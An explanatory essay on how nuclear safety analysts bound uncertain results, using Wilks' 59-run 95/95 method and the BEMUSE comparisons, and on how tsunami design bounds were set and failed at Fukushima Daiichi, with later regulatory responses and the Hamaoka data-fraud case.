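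Running the code for every combination of input values would take too long. Even seven inputs with three values each give 2,187 combinations. In the 1989 demonstration, the analysts made a limited number of runs, fitted a simple formula to the results and sampled the formula thousands of times. This method works only when there are few inputs, and the formula adds its own errors.

Analysts at GRS, a German reactor-safety organisation, instead draw a random value for every uncertain input at once, run the code itself, and repeat with new values. The number of runs they need depends on the statement they want to make about the result, not on the number of inputs.

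### Why 59 runs

That number comes from a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Let $Q$ be the true 95th percentile of the peak cladding temperature, which nobody knows. Each random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below $Q$. If the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fall below it is $0.95^n$. The highest result therefore exceeds $Q$ with probability

$\beta = 1 - 0.95^n$

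The probability that the highest result exceeds the 95th percentile is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59. The highest of 59 results therefore exceeds at least 95% of possible results with 95% statistical confidence, which is known as a 95/95 statement. The derivation doesn't assume a normal distribution or any other particular shape.

An analyst can also use the second-highest result. It falls below $Q$ if no run exceeds $Q$ or only one does, so the confidence becomes

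$\beta = 1 - 0.95^n - n(0.05)(0.95)^{n-1}$

Using the second-highest result as the bound requires 93 runs for 95% confidence, and using the third-highest requires 124. The extra runs usually give a lower and steadier bound. With the invented distribution above, the true 95th percentile is 1,884°F. The median bound is about 1,953°F using the highest of 59 results, 1,935°F using the second-highest of 93, and 1,926°F using the third-highest of 124.

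### Reading one set of results

Suppose an analyst makes 59 runs for this plant. The lowest peak cladding temperature is 1,452°F, the median is 1,700°F, and the five highest are 1,856, 1,871, 1,893, 1,917 and 1,968°F. The 95/95 bound is 1,968°F, which is 232°F below the limit.

The 95% confidence means that if many analysts each made 59 runs in the same way, about 95% of them would get a bound above the true 95th percentile. The other 5% would get one that was too low, and they couldn't tell from their results. Temperatures above the bound are also possible, since the next run has a one-in-60 chance of coming out hotter than all 59.

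Discarding the 1,968°F run as an outlier and reporting 1,917°F, the second-highest of the 59 results, would give only 80% confidence that the reported temperature exceeds the true 95th percentile. If the hottest run failed because of a numerical fault, the analyst should correct the fault and rerun the same inputs, since dropping the run would bias the sample towards mild accidents.

### What happens on a second try

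Pál and Makai object that a repeat can easily give a higher bound. They drew 58 values (the required number, rounded down) from a skewed distribution with a known 95th percentile of 27.7, and the highest was about 45. They then repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The highest value ranged from 22.6 to 132.3 and exceeded 45 in 224 of the repeats.

The figure of 224 depends on chance in the first set of runs. If two analysts each make 59 runs in the same way, either set is equally likely to contain the hottest one, so a single repeat gives a higher bound half the time. Pál and Makai prove more generally that, before the first set is drawn, the number of repeats that will give a higher bound is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000.

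This doesn't refute the 95/95 statement, because 949 of the 1,000 highest values in the same simulation exceeded the true 95th percentile, close to the 950 that the formula predicts. The objection is valid against treating the bound as a maximum, which it was never meant to be.

It does expose a practical weakness, though. Suppose the limit in this simulation were 40. The distribution puts 99.1% of outcomes below 40, so the plant comfortably meets the 95% standard. Yet all 59 runs would stay below 40 only about 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, the plant would fail despite meeting the standard, and its owner would have a strong incentive to repeat the runs.

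If an analyst repeats the analysis and keeps the lowest bound, the confidence that this bound exceeds the true 95th percentile falls to about 91% with two bounds and 61% with ten. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the analyst fixed the number of runs and the random-number generator's starting value before seeing any results. An analyst who plans for 118 runs from the start can properly use the second-highest result as the bound.

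### Several limits at once

The same accident must also stay within the limits on oxidation and hydrogen. Suppose 4% of possible outcomes exceed the temperature limit and a different 4% exceed the oxidation limit. The outcomes would pass a 95% test for either limit alone, but 8% of them would exceed one of the two.

*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002) shows the effect with 100 simulated pairs of weakly related results. Four pairs fell outside the acceptable region. At 95% confidence, the lower bound on the share of acceptable outcomes was 93.8% when each result was judged separately, but only 91.1% when the two were judged together.

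To find upper bounds that hold jointly for two results, the analyst can take the highest temperature, set that run aside, and then take the highest oxidation among the remaining runs. An outcome can exceed either bound, and the number of runs required is the same as for bounding a single result by its second-highest value. Two results therefore need 93 runs, and three need 124. Westinghouse's ASTRUM method, which the NRC approved in 2004, uses 124 runs to cover temperature, local oxidation and total hydrogen.

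An analyst who needs only a yes or no can use fewer runs. Each run passes if it meets every limit, and if all 59 pass, there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes meet all the limits. Pál and Makai favour this kind of test, though it doesn't measure the distance to any limit. Under the NRC guide, an analyst may not have to treat oxidation and hydrogen separately if they can show that meeting the temperature limit makes meeting the other limits at least as likely, because both depend strongly on temperature.

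### Eleven teams and one experiment

Engineers cannot break a real plant's largest pipe to check a bound, so the closest substitute was LOFT, a 50-megawatt test reactor in Idaho with nuclear fuel about half the normal length. In experiment L2-5, in June 1982, its operators simulated the complete break of a main inlet pipe and let the coolant pumps run down quickly. They measured a peak cladding temperature of 1,077 K (804°C, or 1,479°F).

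In the 2000s, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency used this experiment to compare uncertainty methods in a programme called BEMUSE. Eleven teams from ten organisations in eight countries each calculated a range for the main results, including the peak cladding temperature. All but one sampled the uncertain inputs, much as GRS does. The exception, the University of Pisa's team, derived its range from its code's errors in earlier tests.

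Most of the ranges for the peak temperature contained the measured value. This is weaker support than it seems, because the teams knew that value beforehand and a wide enough range will contain almost any value. The ranges also differed greatly in width because the teams had chosen different inputs to vary and different distributions for them, often by judgment, and had modeled the reactor differently.

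A follow-up programme, PREMIUM, examined how teams derive the distributions. Teams derived distributions for reflood from one set of German experiments, then used them to predict a French set. Several teams' ranges fitted the German experiments but missed many of the French measurements. A distribution fitted to one test rig may therefore be too narrow for another rig, or for a reactor, which differs from both.

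### What the 95/95 statement leaves out

Wilks' formula covers only the error from making a limited number of runs, not errors in the code or the input distributions. Suppose each of the five effects in the invented example has a standard deviation of 75°F, not the 50°F the analyst assumed. The true 95th percentile is then 1,976°F. The highest of 59 runs from the analyst's distribution will exceed that figure only about one time in three, although the analyst will report 95% confidence.

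More runs make this worse. With a larger sample, an analyst who uses the appropriate lower-ranked result gets a bound closer to the assumed 95th percentile of 1,884°F, and so further below the true 95th percentile. The report would look more precise, but its bound would be less likely to be high enough.

If a code leaves out a physical effect, every run in a sample shares the error, so the spread of the results cannot reveal it. For example, uranium dioxide pellets conduct heat less well as they age, so at a given power they run hotter and store more heat. In 2009 and 2011, the NRC warned plants that some approved codes ignored this, including codes used in realistic analyses. Experiments might not have revealed the error either. The NRC notes in its guide that most tests of whole accidents use electrically heated rods, so they cannot check how a code treats the fuel itself.

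The result also depends on how the analyst divides the plant into computational cells. Dusic and colleagues recommend keeping, as far as possible, a layout with which the code has already reproduced experiments on the same kind of accident. Those tests would not cover a layout changed for the plant calculation.

An analyst who doubts the distributions can change them and see how far the bound moves, though this tests only the changes the analyst thinks of making. Widening all five effects from 50°F to 75°F raises the median bound from 1,953°F to about 2,080°F. Since both are below 2,200°F, the analyst doesn't need to decide which width is right. The comparison works best with the same random numbers, because the bounds from two fresh sets of 59 runs would differ by chance even if the distributions were unchanged.

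Another response, which the NRC guide permits, is to hold the least understood inputs at their worst plausible values and sample the rest. With two of the five effects fixed at their 95th percentiles, the median bound is about 2,060°F. Fixing them reduces the margin to the limit by roughly 110°F, but the analyst has to defend only an upper value for each of the two effects rather than a whole distribution. This is probably the better choice when data are scarce, as long as the analyst knows which direction is worse. For inputs such as the leak rate, finding that out takes several calculations.

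### Approving the process instead of the model

At present, a US plant usually needs a licence amendment before changing any element of an approved calculation method, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". It can switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. The Commission wrote this restriction in 1999 to protect the margins on which it had based its licences.

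The NRC's July 2026 proposal would add an optional rule, 10 CFR 50.221. Under it, a plant could seek approval for a programme of verification (checking that a code solves its equations correctly), validation (comparing the code with experiments) and uncertainty quantification (stating how wrong the code may be). The plant could then change a method without asking the NRC first, if the NRC had approved the programme for that method and the new version met the programme's criteria.

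The NRC argues that the present rule discourages plants from adopting better tools, because even a more accurate method can require an amendment. It points to the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on assessing the credibility of models, and to similar work in aviation. Developers of new reactors could improve their methods as operating data came in, without a full review each time. The NRC accepts that one generic programme would not suit every reactor and every kind of calculation.

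Changing the calculation method can also hide the effect of a change in the plant. If a modification makes the cladding 60°F hotter and a new method lowers the calculated temperature by 100°F, the result falls by 40°F even though the cladding is hotter. Partly for this reason, the NRC staff in 1997 would not accept comparisons between two methods and required plants to use the same method for calculations before and after a change. A programme under the new rule would need to do the same.

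The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a US group that promotes advanced reactors, raised two general concerns relevant to this proposal in a public comment on the whole July package. According to Miranda McGuire's summary, the group wants the NRC to make sure that its overlapping rules do not contradict one another and to keep the guardrails needed to protect health and the environment.

In BEMUSE, teams followed similar procedures for the same experiment but produced very different uncertainty ranges, because the procedures left the choice of inputs and distributions to them. Approving a process would therefore give the NRC little assurance about the results unless it also reviewed how a plant made those choices. The case for flexibility is strongest for new reactors, because their methods will need frequent correction, but these reactors also have the fewest experiments that a plant's staff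 could use to find errors in those methods.

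## Setting the size of a natural hazard, and how it went wrong at Fukushima Daiichi

A pipe's diameter limits how widely it can break, but earthquakes and floods have no such obvious limit, so designers have to choose how large an earthquake or flood the plant must withstand. They can do this in two ways.

In deterministic hazard analysis, the analyst lists the known sources, such as undersea faults, works out the worst event each could produce, and designs for the one that would affect the site most severely. In probabilistic hazard analysis, the analyst estimates how often the water would exceed each height. Plotting these frequencies against height gives a hazard curve, from which the designer reads off the height for a chosen frequency, often once in 10,000 years.

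### How little a short record proves

Written records of earthquakes near Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, went back about 400 years when its designers used them. If a certain flood comes on average once in 10,000 years, the chance that it appears in such a record is

$1 - 0.9999^{400} \approx 4\%$

A record with no such flood is therefore to be expected, and it is weak evidence of the flood's true frequency. With no events in 400 years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/400, or one flood every 130 years. At that rate, a plant running for 40 years would have a 26% chance of experiencing such a flood.

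Analysts can partly make up for a short record by adding a margin or by digging for sand that ancient tsunamis left inland. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 study by the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that engineers in the 1960s and 1970s commonly added a margin by raising the largest recorded magnitude and assuming that the earthquake would strike at the point nearest the site.

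A third approach is to pool records from similar places. Four earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more struck in the century before 2011, all in subduction zones, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another. The world has very roughly 40,000 kilometres of these zones. If such earthquakes were equally likely everywhere along them, a 500-kilometre stretch would have one about every 2,000 years. This estimate is crude, since some zones may be unable to produce such an earthquake, but it is more informative than 400 years without one on a single stretch.

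### Disagreement on a hazard curve

To build a hazard curve, the analyst adds up the contributions of all the sources:

$\lambda(h) = \sum_i \nu_i\,P_i(h)$

Here $\lambda(h)$ is the yearly frequency of water above height $h$, $\nu_i$ is the yearly frequency of earthquakes of type $i$, and $P_i(h)$ is the chance that one such earthquake sends water above $h$. Where experts disagree, the analyst makes a separate curve for each view and gives it a weight, in an arrangement called a logic tree.

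In an invented example, most experts think that great earthquakes cannot happen off a certain coast, and their curve puts water above 10 metres at 10⁻⁶ a year. A minority think that one happens every 1,000 years and that half of them would send water above 10 metres, which gives 5×10⁻⁴ a year. If the minority view gets a weight of 10%, the average is:

$0.9\times10^{-6} + 0.1\times5\times10^{-4} \approx 5\times10^{-5}$

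Nearly all of that average comes from the minority. The median is still 10⁻⁶ and the 95th percentile is 5×10⁻⁴, so the three usual summaries of the same logic tree (average, median and 95th percentile) differ by a factor of up to 500. Raising the minority's weight to 50% would increase the average to 2.5×10⁻⁴. The method makes the disagreement visible, but the average still depends on weights that someone has to choose.

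### From 3 metres to 15.7

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi on a bluff 30 to 35 metres high. It lowered the site for Units 1–4 to 10 metres above sea level, which brought the buildings closer to firm rock and made it cheaper to pump seawater up for cooling. The seawater pumps stood on ground at 4 metres.

The IAEA study and the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) trace the company's estimates of the maximum tsunami height. Heights are in metres above a local datum about 0.7 metres below mean sea level.

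| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 Chilean tsunami, as measured at a port 50 km south | 3.122 m | Used it for the licence |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method | 5.7 m | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2008 | Magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m at the shore, up to 15.7 m on the site | Called for more study |
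| 2008 | Repeat of the Jogan earthquake of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m at the shore | Called for more study |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the pumps again |

The 2002 method was deterministic. It prescribed which faults to consider, based on past tsunamis, and none of them lay in the deep trench directly off Fukushima. TEPCO ran 145 simulations, varying details such as the position and angle of each fault, but none covered a tsunami starting in that part of the trench.

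In July 2002, five months after the engineers published their method, the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters said an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. In its 2011 chronology, *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, TEPCO explains that no tsunami was known to have started in that area, so no model of one existed. The company left the forecast for the engineers' society to consider in its work on probabilistic methods.

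TEPCO tried those methods, using a logic tree, in a 2006 conference paper, *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*. According to the IAEA, the trial gave a frequency of between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ a year for a tsunami above 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. The company treated this as a test of the method, not an estimate of the site's actual risk. The same year, a study group of utilities and the regulator noted that a 14-metre tsunami could flood the turbine buildings and disable power equipment (The Japan Times, 2012).

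For the 2008 calculation, TEPCO took the fault model of an 1896 earthquake farther north and applied it to the trench off Fukushima. In the calculation, the water reached 15.7 metres on the southern part of the plant's 10-metre-high ground. The company then asked the engineers' society to review the choice of faults, which would take about three years. It also searched the coast for sand from the Jogan tsunami, and found some north of the plant but none to the south. It told the regulator about the Jogan work in 2009, but explained its high estimates only on 7 March 2011. Because the earlier revisions had been voluntary, the official design basis was still 3.122 metres.

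### 11 March 2011

At 14:46 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured about 500 kilometres of the trench. Units 1, 2 and 3, which were running, shut down automatically. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. The main wave arrived about 50 minutes later. TEPCO found that water had reached 14 to 15 metres above the datum across most of the seaward side of the main building area, so it was 4 to 5 metres deep around the buildings.

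Seawater poured in through doors, air intakes and hatches. It wrecked the pumps that carried heat to the sea. Twelve of the 13 diesel generators stopped working, some because they were flooded and others because they lost their cooling or switchboards. Most of the diesels, switchboards and batteries were in basements. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, leaving the operators without instrument readings.

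The three cores melted because there was no working way to replace the water that decay heat boiled off. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) estimates that damage began 4 to 7 hours after the loss of power in Unit 1, 36 to 50 hours after in Unit 3, and 75 to 85 hours after in Unit 2. Hydrogen from the hot cladding exploded in three reactor buildings. One air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6, on higher ground, survived and kept Units 5 and 6 cool.

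### Why the shaking did less harm than the water

The earthquake also shook the plant harder than had been assumed. At the base of Unit 2, instruments recorded a peak east–west acceleration of 550 gal (a gal is one centimetre per second squared), compared with 438 in TEPCO's latest reassessment and 250 in the original design. The IAEA concluded that the shaking had no serious effect on plant safety, although Japan's parliamentary inquiry had suspected that the shaking might have broken a pipe or stopped a diesel generator in Unit 1. The IAEA found that the generator failed only after the tsunami had stopped the seawater pumps.

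Japanese designers had also made the buildings strong enough to withstand a steady sideways load three times that in the ordinary building code. Steel and concrete usually bend and crack before they collapse, so shaking 26% above the reassessed level could use up some margin without causing a sudden failure.

Flood damage can rise sharply once water passes certain levels, known as cliff edges. At Fukushima Daiichi the first was at about 6 metres, where water would reach the raised seawater pumps, and the second was at 10 metres, the level of the buildings. After the 2006 study group, TEPCO reasoned that losing the pumps would not cut all power unless water reached the buildings, because the plant also had air-cooled diesels. This was probably right, but it meant that avoiding a total loss of power depended on the water staying below 10 metres. The 2008 calculation for a repeat of the Jogan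 earthquake put the water less than 1.5 metres below that level. The ground also sank by about 0.66 metres in the 2011 earthquake, which would have cut that margin by nearly half.

Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south, shows what a flood between the two levels might have done. The tsunami there was about 9 metres high, and the main ground level was 12 metres. The water flooded part of the site and disabled most of the diesel generators and seawater pumps, but one power line from the grid survived. Workers replaced motors and laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable, and all four reactors were in cold shutdown within four days.

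### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than any other nuclear plant and met a tsunami of about 13 metres, as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi. Its main ground level was 14.8 metres, and the ground sank by about a metre in the earthquake, which left it less than a metre above the water. Seawater still entered one basement through a pump conduit and disabled two of the eight diesel generators, but one of the five grid lines survived, and all three reactors reached cold shutdown within a day.

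The first official estimates of tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa were almost the same. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that an in-house committee at Tohoku Electric, Onagawa's owner, interviewed local people in 1968 and estimated about 3 metres. But the committee also considered the great tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose heights at the site were unknown, and chose ground nearly 12 metres above its estimate. The company later raised the estimate to 9.1 metres and then 13.6, both still below the level of the buildings.

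The comparison is slightly unfair to TEPCO. Onagawa lies among narrow inlets that amplify tsunamis, on a coast where waves had reached 38 metres within living memory. Fukushima's coast is straight and had no such history. Still, Onagawa's large margin protected it from errors in its estimates, and its narrow escape in 2011 shows that the margin was not excessive.

### Whether TEPCO should have acted

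The tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that any experienced specialist would have caught the mistakes. Standard practice was to assume that the largest earthquake on record could strike anywhere along the same coast, yet neighbouring plants used different design earthquakes. In November 2010 TEPCO still gave the highest water level as 5.7 metres, a 4.4-metre tsunami plus a 1.3-metre tide. Synolakis and Kânoğlu object that TEPCO's computer grid, with 20-metre cells, was too coarse to represent the breakwater, and that TEPCO treated the water's height at the shore as its greatest height on land. A long wave that hits a vertical wall can climb to more than twice its height.

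TEPCO replied that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that it had followed the accepted standard, and that the government's disaster council had left such an earthquake out of its planning. A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the 2008 work assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". The company also pointed out that the 2011 earthquake was different from the two it had modelled. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method TEPCO had followed, later acknowledged that its engineers and researchers had failed to estimate the scale of the event.

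The calculation behind the 15.7-metre figure predicted the 2011 tsunami less well than the figure suggests. It assumed a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, and the real one was magnitude 9.0, which releases about 16 times as much energy. It also put the water in front of Units 1–4 at no more than 9.3 metres, when the real tsunami was about 13 metres. Japan's Supreme Court relied on this kind of difference in June 2022 when it ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees. The court reasoned that a sea wall designed from the calculation would mainly have protected the south side, and that the real tsunami would still have come over the east side.

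Other courts disagreed about what the executives should have done. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them of criminal negligence, ruling that they had no duty to stop the reactors because the 2002 forecast was too unreliable. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two in March 2025, after the third had died. In a shareholders' suit, the district court ruled in 2022 that four former executives owed the company 13.3 trillion yen because they could have made the main buildings watertight. The Tokyo High Court reversed that ruling in June 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami from the information they had.

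The official inquiries were harsher than the final rulings. The parliamentary commission called the accident man-made. The National Research Council did not set out to judge TEPCO, but it found the company's lack of urgency after 2008 "puzzling", because TEPCO had acted promptly on new information about earthquakes. The Council suggested that TEPCO could have moved or sealed equipment, but warned that this might not have been enough. Synolakis and Kânoğlu reject that warning as an excuse. They estimate that putting the generators 6 metres above the ground would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

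That estimate is probably too low, because raised generators are useless if the switchboards stay in a flooded basement. But some such measure could be justified without predicting the 2011 earthquake, even on evidence too weak to justify closing the plant. The Japanese government has put the cost of the accident at more than 20 trillion yen, or roughly $200 billion. If a flood above 10 metres would cause such an accident, the expected loss over 20 years is $4 million at TEPCO's lowest trial frequency, 10⁻⁶ a year, and $40 million at 10⁻⁵.

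### Revising the bound

Before 2011, Japanese law did not let the regulator impose new design requirements on existing plants. In July 2013 a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, issued standards that apply to both existing and new plants. Operators must set a design tsunami from modern evidence, keep it out with walls and watertight doors, and prepare for the loss of all normal power. Operators must also look back 400,000 years for signs of fault activity if the geological layers normally used to date a fault's last movement are missing.

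New evidence can show that a bound is too low while the defences based on it are still being built. In 2012, Chubu Electric was building an 18-metre sea wall at its Hamaoka plant, southwest of Tokyo, when a new forecast put the possible tsunami nearby at 21 metres (Claims Journal, 2012). The company raised the wall to 22 metres.

The earthquake bound at Hamaoka failed in a different way. Chubu told the regulator that, to set the bound, it had generated 20 sets of simulated seismic waves under different conditions and taken the one closest to their average as representative. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that outside lawyers found employees had first picked the wave they wanted and then chosen the other 19 to make it look average. The lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of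 225 suspect assessments. In September 2026 Chubu said that it would withdraw its application to restart two reactors and that its president and chairman would resign. On 1 December, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026) relayed Japanese media reports that the regulator's staff had given the case the most serious of four ratings.

Suppose a fairly chosen set of waves would average 1,000 gal, but the company wants 800 gal. It can pick one wave of 800 gal and 19 others that average 800 gal, and a reviewer who checks only those 20 will find nothing wrong. The reviewer needs a record of every calculation, including the discarded ones, as with the repeated computer runs in best-estimate analysis.

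In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told every nuclear plant to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards by modern methods, and many of the new flood estimates exceeded the design basis. The NRC staff drafted a rule that would have required plants to protect their new emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to require protection only against the original design-basis hazards. The majority preferred to handle the new figures plant by plant, ordering changes where the agency could justify them. The two dissenters objected that plants could go on preparing for floods based on outdated estimates after the government had asked for better ones.

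The majority's approach avoids expensive work at sites where a higher flood would do little harm. But it also means that, as in Japan before 2011, a plant can have a newer, higher flood estimate while its binding requirement stays the same. Unlike in Japan, the NRC had received and reviewed the new estimates and had the power to act on them.

### Protection that does not depend on the bound

The emergency equipment in that dispute is mostly portable pumps and generators, which the NRC ordered for every US plant in 2012. Plants first rely on installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect the portable sets, and finally receive more from depots in Memphis and Phoenix. This approach is meant to keep the core cool without anyone having to predict what will cause a loss of power.

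Portable equipment works as a backup only if it survives and arrives in time. The crew at Fukushima Daini needed about a day and a half for their repairs, and had a working grid line throughout. At Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, damage began within 4 to 7 hours, so portable equipment would have helped only if something already installed had kept the core cool until workers could connect the portable equipment. The strongest argument for the dissenters' position is that a generator stored where the recalculated flood can reach it depends on the same bound it is supposed to back up.

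### Scaling the hazard to the reactor

The NRC's licensing proposal of July 2026 would base the required protection on how much harm a reactor could do. An applicant would assume that an extreme natural event causes widespread equipment failure, and then calculate the "unmitigated" radiation dose at the edge of the site, counting only the fuel's own chemical and physical properties as reducing it. Reactors would fall into two tiers, divided at 25 rem, which is about 80 years of natural background radiation in the United States. Draft guidance divides sites into five categories tied to earthquake design standards. Equipment whose failure would do more harm would have to withstand rarer events.

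The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the idea, which could spare a very small reactor the geological studies that a large one needs. But it found the guidance unclear on whether applicants must consider a surge in power that the control rods fail to stop. In some very small reactors, such a surge could release far more radioactivity than a loss of cooling. The committee also warned that the public might mistake the unmitigated dose, calculated under deliberately unrealistic conditions, for a forecast.

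The dose also depends on where the boundary is. If the dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, a rough assumption, a reactor that gives 50 rem at 400 metres gives 25 rem at about 635 metres. Buying more land could therefore move an unchanged reactor to the lower tier. That is reasonable in terms of the neighbours' exposure, but the reactor would be no better able to survive a flood.
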